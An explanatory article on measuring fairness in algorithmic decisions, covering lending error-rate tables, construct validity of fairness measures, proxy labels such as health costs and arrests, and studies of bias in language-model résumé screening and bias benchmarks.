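# Measuring fairness in algorithmic decisions, and the risk that the measures replace justice

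## Scores, thresholds and error rates in automated decisions

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether organisations make just decisions about people when they use computed scores. Lenders use such scores to grant or refuse credit, employers to shortlist candidates, courts to set bail, and hospitals and welfare offices to decide who gets help. Researchers, auditors and regulators mostly judge these systems by fairness metrics, which are statistics that they take as a sign of whether a system is fair. These metrics usually compare groups, generally protected groups, whose members share a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law restricts discrimination. Psychologists studying educational and employment tests worked out similar statistics in the 1960s and 1970s. Interest revived after 2016, when the newsroom ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict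 reoffending, wrongly marked Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white ones. The company behind COMPAS disputed the analysis.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, distinguishes several ways to automate such decisions. An agency may turn eligibility rules that officials have already written into code. A school may train software to reproduce the marks that human graders gave to past essays. A lender with no existing rule may have a computer find one in the differences between past borrowers who repaid and those who did not. Lending is the most established use of rules found in data, and lenders have had some reason to like the results. The textbook's *Introduction* cites a 2002 study of mortgage underwriting in which automated decisions were more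 accurate and less racially disparate than manual ones.

### From past records to a decision

A lender begins with records of past borrowers' incomes, debts and missed payments. *Introduction* calls this stage measurement but says the word is misleading, because someone has to choose what to record and in which categories. The law rules out some of these choices. *Comment for 1002.2*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the US equal-credit rules, allows a statistical scoring system to use age as a variable but no other protected characteristic, and only if the lender does not count old age against an applicant.

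Deleting a column such as sex from the records can leave the same information in other columns. The textbook's chapter on *Classification* gives the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which at the time of writing had a small correlation with being female. One such detail reveals almost nothing about a person's sex, but a whole browsing history contains many of them, and together they can identify it fairly reliably. A lender therefore cannot show that two groups fare alike by deleting a column, and has to examine its decisions.

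The label is the recorded outcome that the system learns to predict and that its developers later score it against. Even "default" needs a precise definition, because defaults differ in how much money the lender recovers and how long it waits. *Classification* uses figures that the US Federal Reserve published on 174,047 people with credit scores. In those figures, a bad outcome meant being at least 90 days late on one or more accounts, or acquiring a public record item or a new collection account, within a set period. Because the score was proprietary, outsiders could not tell whether its makers had trained it on that outcome or on another. Whether any such label represents what a lender or a society ought to care about is a separate question.

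A learning algorithm then searches the labelled records for patterns that connect the details to the label. This produces a model, which takes a new applicant's details and returns a score. Ideally, the score would be the share of people in the population with exactly the same recorded details who repaid. No lender has enough borrowers to calculate this for every possible combination of details, so the model generalises from people who are similar in some respects. If the model is well made, about 70% of the people who receive a score of 0.7 repay. That figure describes the group and does not establish that a particular applicant has a 70% chance of repaying in any deeper sense. A lender that recorded different details might give the same person a different score.

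US regulators have put much of this into law. The Code of Federal Regulations, in *§ 202.2 Definitions* (2022), defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates creditworthiness "mechanically", from key attributes of the applicant and aspects of the transaction. To count as statistically sound, the system must be based on a comparison of creditworthy and noncreditworthy people who applied within a reasonable preceding period, and the lender must revalidate it periodically. The CFPB suggests that lenders could do this by checking the delinquency rate in each score interval.

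A lender turns a score into a decision by setting a threshold, which depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a loan that goes bad loses the lender *k* times what a good loan earns. Approving an applicant whose chance of repaying is *p* then brings an expected gain of *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), in units of the profit on one good loan. This is positive only when *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold is one half. In lending it is usually higher, because the interest on a loan is small compared with the sum the lender could lose. *Classification* gives an example in which the cost is six times the gain, so the threshold is about 0.86. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) simulates a lender for whom the ratio is ten and who approves only scores above roughly 0.9. The first lender would approve an applicant who scores 0.88, and the second would refuse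 the same applicant.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for another. A higher threshold rejects more applicants who would default, but also more who would have repaid. Statisticians plot this trade-off at every threshold as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and use it to see how well a score separates applicants who would repay from those who would default before anyone picks a threshold.

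An applicant whose score meets the threshold gets the loan, either immediately or after an officer has considered further information. The lender tracks the loan's outcome and adds it to the data it will use to train its next model. It has no such outcome for applicants it refused, because they never had a loan to repay. The standard mathematics also assumes that the decision does not affect the outcome. *Classification* notes that this is often false. For example, a college that predicts a student will drop out may offer help, and the student may stay.

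### A lender with two groups of applicants

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 500 would repay a loan and 500 would not. In group B, 200 would repay and 800 would not. In both groups, the lender approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not. The counts are the same whether it reaches these rates with a single threshold or by taking group membership into account, as the lender modelled in *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) may do.

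| | Would repay | Would not repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, approved | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Group A, rejected | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Group B, approved | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| Group B, rejected | 40 | 640 | 680 |

The figures are round to keep the arithmetic simple. At a cost of six to one, this lender would lose money on both groups. A real lender also couldn't fill in the rows for rejected applicants, because nobody observes whether they would have repaid. With those rows filled in, five rates can be calculated directly.

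| Rate | How to compute it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | people who would repay ÷ all applicants | 500/1,000 = 50% | 200/1,000 = 20% |
| Selection rate | people approved ÷ all applicants | 500/1,000 = 50% | 320/1,000 = 32% |
| True positive rate | approved people who would repay ÷ all who would repay | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| False positive rate | approved people who would not repay ÷ all who would not repay | 100/500 = 20% | 160/800 = 20% |
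| Predictive value | approved people who would repay ÷ all approved | 400/500 = 80% | 160/320 = 50% |

The base rate describes the applicants and does not depend on the lender's decisions, while the other four measures describe what the lender did. The true positive rate and the predictive value are easy to confuse because they have the same numerator, the 400 people (160 in group B) who got a loan and will repay it. The true positive rate is that number divided by the number of applicants who would repay, and the predictive value is the same number divided by the number who got a loan.

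Applicants and the institutions that assess them have reason to care about different measures. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) makes this point about hiring. A qualified applicant may care most about the true positive rate, which is their chance of getting the job, while the firm may care most about the predictive value, the chance that someone it hires turns out to be qualified. The same is true of the loan example. Applicants who would repay have an 80% chance of approval in either group, but the lender later finds that one in five of its loans to group A went bad, compared with one in two of its loans to group B. The lender approved 20% of the people who would not repay in each group, but there were 800 of them in group B and 500 in group A, so more of them were approved in group B.

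The meaning of "positive" depends on the task. In the lending example it refers to repayment and approval, the outcome and decision everyone hopes for, so a false positive is a loan that goes bad and a false negative is a person wrongly refused. When the task is to identify people who are a risk, as with bail scores or models that predict default, researchers usually call the bad outcome positive. A false positive is then a person whom the system wrongly flagged as dangerous or unreliable, and the harm falls mainly on that person. *Classification* calls this reversal a frequent source of confusion.

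The table omits accuracy, the share of all decisions that turn out to be correct, because it hides most of what the table shows. The lender decides correctly for 800 of the 1,000 people in each group, so it is 80% accurate for both. It would also be 80% accurate in group B if it refused every applicant, since 800 of the 1,000 would not have repaid.

In practice, auditors also have to estimate these rates from limited data. A random sample of 100 people from group B would include about 20 who would repay, and a true positive rate computed from 20 people has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 17 percentage points. *Access Denied* (2025), a paper on what data outside auditors need, quotes an earlier experiment that found "high uncertainty" in group-by-group estimates at the sample sizes typical of machine learning. Sampling noise may therefore produce a small reported gap between two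 groups or hide a real one.

### Why institutions want a number

Institutions have practical reasons to want one of these rates, or a ratio of two of them, to stand for fairness. A bank that decides on hundreds of thousands of applications cannot have someone read every file for signs of prejudice, but it can compute a few percentages each month. An outside auditor can use the same percentages to check whether outcomes differ systematically between groups without knowing how the model works. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) recounts that auditors of pymetrics, a hiring vendor that had committed itself to fairness, were "comfortable stating" that it had passed, with qualifications. A common format also allows comparison between products and between years. New York City's Local Law 144, discussed in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), requires reports of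 selection rates and impact ratios (one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group) for hiring tools. Numbers also help in court. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) makes evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim or a defence. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry 'Backdoor' Mandate for Audits* describes this as an indirect audit requirement. This legal incentive has been weaker in US lending since 21 July 2026, when the federal credit rule dropped disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, considers it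 unclear whether courts will accept the change.

These reasons don't settle which number to use. The lender above can truthfully report a gap of zero, 18 or 30 percentage points between its two groups, depending on whether it compares true positive rates, selection rates or predictive values. Researchers have made each comparison a named fairness criterion, and *Measuring the right thing* (2025) argues that whoever assesses a system has to justify the choice among them. The philosopher Robert Long also observed, in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), that computer scientists who weigh fairness measures against each other assume that each captures something important, and that philosophers had not yet examined this assumption.

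Even when an institution has good reasons for choosing a fairness measure, the measure might come to replace what it was meant to track. This might happen in behaviour, if a lender's staff work to bring a gap under some limit and then stop asking whether they have wronged any of the people they refused. It might also happen in meaning, if people come to understand "fair" as "under the limit" and no longer see a complaint about a system that meets the limit as a complaint about fairness. The change in meaning is a bigger claim, and evidence that staff chase a number does not establish it. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives a case where both could happen. Engineers can narrow the gap in error rates between racial groups in facial analysis software, and many firms find such parity fairly easy to achieve, but a smaller gap does not address the objection of people who say that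 the software serves oppressive purposes and should not be used on them at all.

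## Fairness as something that can only be measured indirectly

The lender with two groups of applicants can report a gap of zero, 18 or 30 percentage points, and more careful counting would not show which of these is the gap in fairness. Nobody can observe fairness directly. Social scientists call such a quality a construct, and they have spent decades developing methods to measure others, such as intelligence and political ideology. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) applied these methods to automated decisions. They argue that computer scientists often confuse a construct with the number that represents it, and that many of the harms people attribute to unfair systems come from a mismatch between the two.

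An operationalisation of a construct is a choice of observable quantities to represent it and a rule for combining them. For example, a researcher might use income as a proxy for socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others. This involves two assumptions. The first is that status, *s*, depends on true income, *i*, in some definite way, for example *s* = *i*. The second is that recorded income reflects true income in some definite way, for example without error. A wealthy artist who earns little breaks the first assumption, because the artist's status is higher than their income suggests.

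Universal Credit, a UK benefit for people on low incomes, could mismeasure a claimant's income. Its software added up the wages the person received during a one-month window that began when they submitted the claim. Someone with a monthly salary of £1,000 might be paid on 30 March and again on 29 April. If both payments fell in one window, the software treated the person as earning £2,000 a month and reduced the benefit. Jacobs and Wallach take this example from Human Rights Watch.

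Errors matter more for fairness when they differ between groups. On dating websites both men and women overstate their height, but men do it more often and by more. Averaging thousands of profiles would not remove this error, and anyone who compared the averages would overestimate the difference between the sexes.

Many US school districts use "value-added" scores to measure how effective their teachers are. EVAAS, a widely used system, models a pupil's test score *y* as the state or district average μ plus the effects τ of the pupil's current and earlier teachers, each weighted by that teacher's share *w* of the teaching time: *y* = μ + Σ*w*τ. It assumes every teacher is average until pupils' results move the estimate up or down. The formula has no separate term for a pupil's illness or a family crisis, so their effects go into an error term that the model assumes is zero on average.

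### Testing a measure

A measure is reliable if similar inputs give similar results. Jacobs and Wallach focus on test-retest reliability, which means that repeated measurements agree as long as the construct has not changed. Tim Clifford, a New York City middle school teacher with 26 years of experience, received a value-added score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. The quality of his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. The developers of Universal Credit could have found their error with the same kind of test, by starting the window on different days and checking whether a claimant's measured income changed. But measurements can differ without being wrong if the construct itself has changed, as height does in most adults as they age.

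A reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct its makers say it measures. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects. In their view, evidence and argument can support a measurement's validity but never settle it.

Face validity, the weakest of these, means only that the results look plausible. Income has face validity as a proxy for socioeconomic status because it places a chief executive above a barista. A teacher score that jumps 90 points in a year does not look plausible.

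An operationalisation has content validity if it covers the whole construct and nothing else. This requires a reasonably clear understanding of the construct, the right quantities, and the right way of combining them. The COMPAS score defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, so it counts false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest. EVAAS may combine its quantities wrongly, because teachers' effects on a pupil may not simply add up.

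Researchers check convergent validity by comparing a measure with established measures of the same construct. These can disagree, as they did for Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher who received a low value-added score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and students' parents. Agreement is reassuring only if the other measures are good. COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other systems that also count arrests, but all would share the same fault.

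Discriminant validity is about whether the measure has captured some other construct. In the United States, socioeconomic status is somewhat related to gender and more closely related to race. A measure of status that correlated perfectly with gender, or not at all with race, would be flawed.

A measure has predictive validity if it predicts things that should be related to the construct but that its makers did not build into it. Measurements of height, for example, should help predict weight. Developers usually run a different test, which checks whether a model predicts the label it was trained to predict when applied to new people. A US health-care model could pass that test by predicting the cost of care accurately and still be a poor measure of need, because Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy.

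Hypothesis validity is similar, and some researchers do not separate the two. A measure has it when the results support what researchers have good reason to believe about the construct, such as that people of higher socioeconomic status tend to be healthier. Measuring status by income mostly supports this belief, but students from wealthy families often have low incomes and good health. Such exceptions can show a researcher that income leaves out wealth.

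Finally, consequential validity concerns the effects of using a measure. A kitchen designer may measure a client's standing height correctly, but a counter based on that measurement will be too high to use for a client in a wheelchair.

### Disputes about formulas and disputes about values

Most of these tests are hard to apply unless people agree on what the construct is, and they do not agree on what fairness is. Jacobs and Wallach call it an essentially contested construct, an idea they take from the philosopher W. B. Gallie. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) gives the example of two people who disagree about whether a picture is painted in oils or in tempera. They agree on what it means to paint in oils, so examining the paint can settle the matter. With concepts such as art, democracy and social justice, people disagree about the proper use of the concept itself. Gallie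 set out seven conditions for such a concept, and philosophers still dispute whether any concept meets them. Jacobs and Wallach need only the weaker claim that people understand fairness in several conflicting ways and that measurement cannot settle which is right.

From this, Jacobs and Wallach conclude that computer scientists' disputes over fairness formulas are really disputes about values. In the COMPAS controversy, for example, ProPublica and the company calculated different statistics, which represent different views of what a defendant is owed. Another long-running debate is whether a system should treat similar individuals similarly or treat groups similarly. Jacobs and Wallach think this debate is about how much one person's experience should count when the figures for the groups balance. Some understandings of fairness may not fit a comparison of groups at all. They cite a philosopher's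 list of four conceptions of equal opportunity and estimate that group comparisons could represent at most one or two.

They object to conducting these arguments in mathematics because it shuts out the people the systems affect. They want anyone who proposes a metric to state which understanding of fairness it represents. Others can then reject that understanding, or accept it and test whether the metric captures it.

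To check how far their claim holds, we can ask whether a dispute would continue if both sides had complete and accurate records. The dispute over the lender's three gaps would continue, because the table of its decisions already includes what the rejected applicants would have done and still does not settle which gap matters.

People with any view of justice should accept some corrections to fairness measurements. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave language models applications that differed only in the applicant's name, which suggested one of six combinations of race and gender. In an early draft, they compared the spread between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups with the difference between two repeated runs. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as evidence of substantial disparity. They later proved that the expected ratio was about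 2.25 even with no disparity, because the range of six random numbers is usually larger than the gap between two.

People can also agree on what fairness means but disagree about which statistic measures it. Suppose two auditors both think that a lender is fair if it approves everyone with at least an 86% chance of repaying and nobody else. The first wants to check that approved borrowers in each group default equally often. The second points out that most approved applicants in one group might have a 98% chance of repaying, and most in the other an 88% chance. About 2% of the former and 12% of the latter would then default, even though the lender applied the same threshold to everyone. Arithmetic is enough to show that the second auditor is right. Jacobs and Wallach's framework allows for technical disputes like this one, but their general claim that debates over fairness definitions are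 about values makes such disputes seem rarer than they are.

Some disputes involve both facts and values. People may disagree about how often arrests miss crimes and whether this differs by race, which are questions of fact. They may also disagree about whether the risk of any new arrest, however minor the offence, is a good reason to detain someone, which is a value judgment. Comparisons between groups also depend on categories such as race and gender, whose meanings people dispute. Jacobs and Wallach prefer to let people report their own race and gender, and warn against having software infer them.

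### When a measure changes what it measures

The psychologist Samuel Messick introduced consequential validity, and specialists in testing have long disagreed about whether it is a form of validity. In the kitchen example, the tape measure was accurate. One could argue that the fault lay in the designer's decision, and that judging the measurement and the decision separately makes it easier to see what to fix.

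Messick included consequences because a measure can affect the construct. The values reflected in its consequences come partly from people's understanding of the construct, and they also shape that understanding. Jacobs and Wallach describe how this might happen. An institution adopts an operationalisation to make decisions. People start to treat the resulting numbers as direct observations and forget the assumptions that produced them, and eventually the measure replaces the construct. If this happened to fairness, a metric could seem more valid without improving, because people would have changed their idea of fairness to fit it. Tests of content validity would then be of little use, since they compare the measure with people's understanding of the construct.

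Jacobs and Wallach's evidence is mostly about harm and changes in behaviour. School districts used value-added scores to allocate resources and decide which teachers to keep. Schools manipulated their scores, and teachers taught to the test. EVAAS also consistently gave lower scores to teachers in schools with more non-white pupils, poorer pupils, English learners and pupils in special education. Jacobs and Wallach think it far more likely that this reflects existing inequalities than that better teachers avoid those schools.

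An institution can judge teachers by test scores even if the people around it don't believe that good teaching consists of raising them. In Wysocki's case, the principal, colleagues and parents kept their own idea of a good teacher, which is why the score looked wrong to them, but Wysocki still lost the job. Jacobs and Wallach rely on historians and sociologists of measurement for the claim that measures change meanings, and they give the example of a website that will not create an account until the user selects "Male" or "Female". They also warn that if a definition of fairness allows developers to label a system "fair", institutions may adopt it without examining it further.

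### Language models that screen or advise

An auditor can at least count a lender's decisions and their outcomes. Language models, which produce text in response to requests, are harder to assess. One may screen résumés, but it may also write a reference or suggest which jobs to apply for. There is usually no record of what the right advice would have been, and an auditor has to decide what counts as worse treatment before measuring it.

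*Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) argues that designers of fairness tests usually go from a broad aim, such as avoiding stereotypes, straight to a dataset and a score, without defining what they want to measure. To fill this gap, the paper uses a principle called Fair Equality of Chances, which extends economic models of equal opportunity. Those models distinguish people's circumstances from their effort. The principle replaces effort with anything that could justify a difference in treatment, such as need, rights or merit.

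The principle has three components. The first is the benefit or harm, *b*, that a person receives from the system. Morally arbitrary factors, *s*, should make no difference to it, and morally decisive factors, *d*, may. A system is fair if, for every value of *d* and any two groups *s* and *s*′,

*F*(*b* | *s*, *d*) = *F*(*b* | *s*′, *d*),

where *F* is the distribution of the benefit. In other words, people who are alike in the respects that matter have the same chances, whichever group they belong to.

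Whether the lender is fair depends on *d*. If the only decisive factor is whether an applicant would repay, the lender is fair, because its true positive and false positive rates are the same in both groups. If nothing about the applicants justifies a difference, it is unfair, because it approves a larger share of group A.

Truong and colleagues use the three components to examine three existing measures of stereotyping in generated text. One has a model complete a sentence such as "My friend is a baker and we..." 50 times, does the same for an accountant, and compares how positive the completions are. Another counts words that mark a group as unusual, and the third scores the emotional content of individual words. All three assume that no factors are morally decisive, so any difference counts as unfair. But less positive completions for one occupation may reflect its pay or hours. The three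 measures also use scales that can't be compared with each other, and none has a threshold for an acceptable result.

The paper does not test a new measure on any model or settle which factors are arbitrary. Better service for paying subscribers might look justified, for example, but it disadvantages people who cannot afford a subscription. The framework leaves that dispute open and requires designers to state their position on it, ideally after consulting the people the system affects.

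### Whether bias benchmarks predict decisions

Developers often test language models for bias with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. A common one is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA. It gives a model a short description of people from different groups and a question about them, then tests whether the model relies on stereotypes to answer.

Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, tested whether such scores are reliable. They gave 13 models questions from BBQ and a second benchmark in 22 formats, running each format five times. The formats differed only in how they presented the answer choices and whether the model had to answer before or after giving its reasons. For the median combination of model and question category, the format explained between 55% and 90% of the variation in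 the score, depending on the type of score. Chance alone would produce about 19%. The remaining variation was between repeated runs, so these percentages do not show that format matters more than the differences between models. However, the models' rankings also changed with the format, and in some categories a model could move from one end of the ranking to the other. The changes in the direction of bias look less serious. In one of the starkest examples, a model's score for sexual orientation was −0.145 in one format and +0.005 in another, on a scale from −1 to 1, which is closer to the bias disappearing than reversing.

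Even a reliable benchmark might not predict how a model behaves in realistic use. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, tested this for stereotypes about gender and occupation. They took three scores from short artificial tests, one of which measures whether a model is more likely to continue "accountant is" with a male or a female word. They calculated equivalent scores for three writing tasks: bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do a particular job, profiles of imaginary software users, and exercises for people learning English. Of three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all the artificial tests. It was the least biased in only two of the nine comparisons on the writing tasks, fewer than the three expected by chance. The results for four versions of a Google model were similar. The results of the writing tasks also conflicted with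 one another, which casts doubt on the idea that a model has a single level of gender bias that any good test would detect. The study covers only one kind of bias, in models that are now old, and none of its tasks involves a decision about a person.

The evidence on hiring is less direct, because the studies mostly compare one hiring test with another rather than checking whether benchmark scores predict decisions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models screen résumés altered to suggest different races and genders. In simple tests, telling the models not to discriminate left very little bias. The researchers then added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates now differed by up to 12%, and any bias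 favoured Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning did not reveal this bias. An employer that used only the simple test would have wrongly concluded that its system treated the groups alike.

Other choices in the design of a test also affect its results. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that the way a researcher signals a person's group can change the result. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), which also uses a hiring task, reports that tests of behaviour often understate the distinctions in a model's internal representations. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), an audit of a screening system with 572 CVs, found small biases, particularly in response to names. The paper states that its results do not certify any model as fair for hiring.

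Models with similar benchmark scores can also behave very differently. For *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) wrote 697 scenarios, including hiring decisions, with two equally qualified candidates from different groups. They asked six models who was likely to be picked and, separately, who should be. Their score is the share of scenarios in which a model treated the candidates equally when asked who should be picked, minus the same share when asked who was likely to be. The score ranged from −0.14 to +0.55, although all six models answered between 91% and 95% of questions in the BBQ benchmark correctly. Bhargava and colleagues do not conclude that BBQ misses something their score captures, and their score has reliability problems of its own. Removing a single word such as "should" from a simplified version of the question changed a model's average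 by up to 0.46.

They also found that when a model had to pick one candidate, it tended to choose the one listed first. Their main tests always listed the candidate from the more privileged group first. As a result, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not treat the candidates equally, it seemed to prefer the privileged one, with a score of +0.61 on a scale from −1 to 1. After they reversed the order and averaged the hiring results, the preference for the candidate listed first was +0.80, while the effect of group was −0.11, a slight preference for the less privileged candidate.

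A résumé screener can treat groups equally and still choose candidates poorly. One that tossed a coin would select each group equally often but choose the better candidate only half the time. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested both equal treatment and the ability to identify the better candidate, using pairs of résumés constructed from 186 job descriptions. In some pairs, one candidate had all the other's relevant qualifications and more. In others, the two were equally qualified and differed only in signals of race and gender, so a valid screener would decline to choose. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate 96% of the time, but many of the nine models scored below 95%, and the models did not reliably decline to choose between equally qualified candidates.

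When they did choose between equals, some models favoured Black and female candidates for jobs such as software engineering. Morla and colleagues studied 7,909 decisions by four models and similarly found that names suggesting white men received the lowest scores in every hiring condition where they detected an effect. The differences, however, were much smaller than the random variation between repeated runs. Castleman and colleagues describe this kind of preference as a sign of "over-alignment", and Karvonen and Marks treat it as a bias to remove. Bhargava and colleagues also use equal treatment as their standard, but they acknowledge that on some theories of justice an employer should favour the disadvantaged candidate when two are equally qualified. Someone who holds such a theory could conclude from the same results that the models were behaving fairly.

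## The predicted outcome as a stand-in for what matters

A lender that trains a model to predict missed payments decides what counts as a good borrower before anyone can compute a fairness metric. True positive rates, false positive rates and predictive values all compare decisions with the label, which here is the record of whether a borrower missed payments. If the label misrepresents one group, an auditor who relies on these metrics takes the misrepresentation as the truth.

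### Choosing what to predict

Data scientists use the term problem formulation for turning a practical aim into the prediction of something in the available records. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of a bank that wants to know who is creditworthy and settles for predicting who will miss a payment. Similarly, an employer looking for personable sales staff may have no record of who is personable and predict sales figures instead.

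*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) draws on the six months one of the two researchers spent as a data scientist at a US company, watching its staff make such choices. A subsidiary, which Passi and Barocas call CarCorp, collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, and sold these "leads" to dealers. CarCorp hoped that better leads would keep the dealers as customers.

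The staff agreed that a good lead was someone a dealer would finance. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had financed, so there was too little data to predict that. Market research suggested that a credit score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances, so the team decided to predict whether each lead's score was above 500. Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies, in which the score stood for the dealer's decision and the decision stood for the quality of the lead. CarCorp had scores for only about 10% of its leads, and only as ranges. Many fell in the range 476–525, which includes scores above and below the threshold. The models did little better than a coin toss, and the company halted the project.

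Passi and Barocas found that people rarely had ethical questions explicitly in mind when making these choices and mostly moved to the next thing they had data for. If the model had worked, an auditor could have checked whether it classified credit scores equally well for different groups, but that check would not have shown whether dealers treated people with the same score alike. The study describes only one project in detail, though the researchers saw similar dynamics in others at the company.

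People may also object to the aim itself. Some US universities predict how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enrol. A university can then split a $20,000 scholarship for one needy student into four smaller awards for wealthier students, who will pay the rest of their fees. Equal error rates would not satisfy a critic who thinks financial aid should go to people who need it.

### Health costs as a proxy for need

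The most detailed evidence on the choice of label comes from US health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial system that hospitals and insurers use to choose patients for care-management programmes. These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

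The researchers had the system's inputs, scores and label, which outsiders seldom get, and could link them to medical records. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, who received primary care at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The system used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next year. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

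The scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who checked them against the label would have found them roughly calibrated within groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But the scores were not calibrated for health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

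This happened because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors, but their data do not show how much each contributes. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicts costs accurately will underestimate the needs of Black patients.

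They then trained three new models the same way, each on a different label, and looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
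| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from costs to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients, to 26.7%. The paper's abstract gives a larger increase, from 17.7% to 46.5%, but this comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a real model would have to predict, so 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

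Doctors' judgment corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of the patients who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions would have raised the share to 29.2%.

The system's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and costs, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They kept the same inputs and training process, and needed no special fairness technique. The new label was still a test when the paper appeared, and the researchers hoped to include the improvements in a later version of the product.

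Illness is also a proxy, because the programmes are supposed to go to the patients who will benefit most, and hospitals assume that these are the sickest. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting costs was reasonable, since one purpose of the programmes is to save money. But the programmes save money mainly by preventing medical crises, which is a reason to predict avoidable costs instead.

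In *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (2020), Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues later questioned whether one better label is enough. They used the synthetic version of the data that Obermeyer's team had released. Adjusting the cost prediction so that race made no direct difference to it only slightly reduced the gap in chronic conditions between Black and white patients with the same score. They also found that the number of chronic conditions itself differed by race among patients whose overall health they estimated to be equal. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of this difference, so it does not establish whether the count understates or overstates Black patients' needs.

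### Arrests as a proxy for crime

Obermeyer's team could compare costs with diagnoses. Courts have no similar record of who has committed a crime, and risk scores usually predict arrests instead.

Suppose that 200 people offend in each of two groups of 1,000. Police patrol one group lightly and arrest 50% of its offenders. They patrol the other heavily and arrest 80%. They arrest no innocent people, and a tool predicts every arrest correctly.

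| | Lightly policed group | Heavily policed group |
|---|---|---|
| People who offend | 200 | 200 |
| People the police arrest and the tool flags | 100 | 160 |
| True positive rate if the outcome is arrest | 100/100 = 100% | 160/160 = 100% |
| True positive rate if the outcome is offending | 100/200 = 50% | 160/200 = 80% |

The tool predicts its label without error in both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds and predictive parity. Yet an offender in the heavily policed group is much more likely to be flagged. An auditor who compared selection rates would see that the tool flags 10% of one group and 16% of the other, but the difference would look justified because it matches the recorded base rates.

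Wrongful arrests would make this worse. If the police also arrested 40 innocent people in the heavily policed group, a perfect predictor of arrest would flag all 40, and its developers would count each as a correct prediction. Passi and Barocas point out that when the training and test data contain the same mistakes, nobody can tell from them when the model is wrong. Detecting those errors requires a separate source of information.

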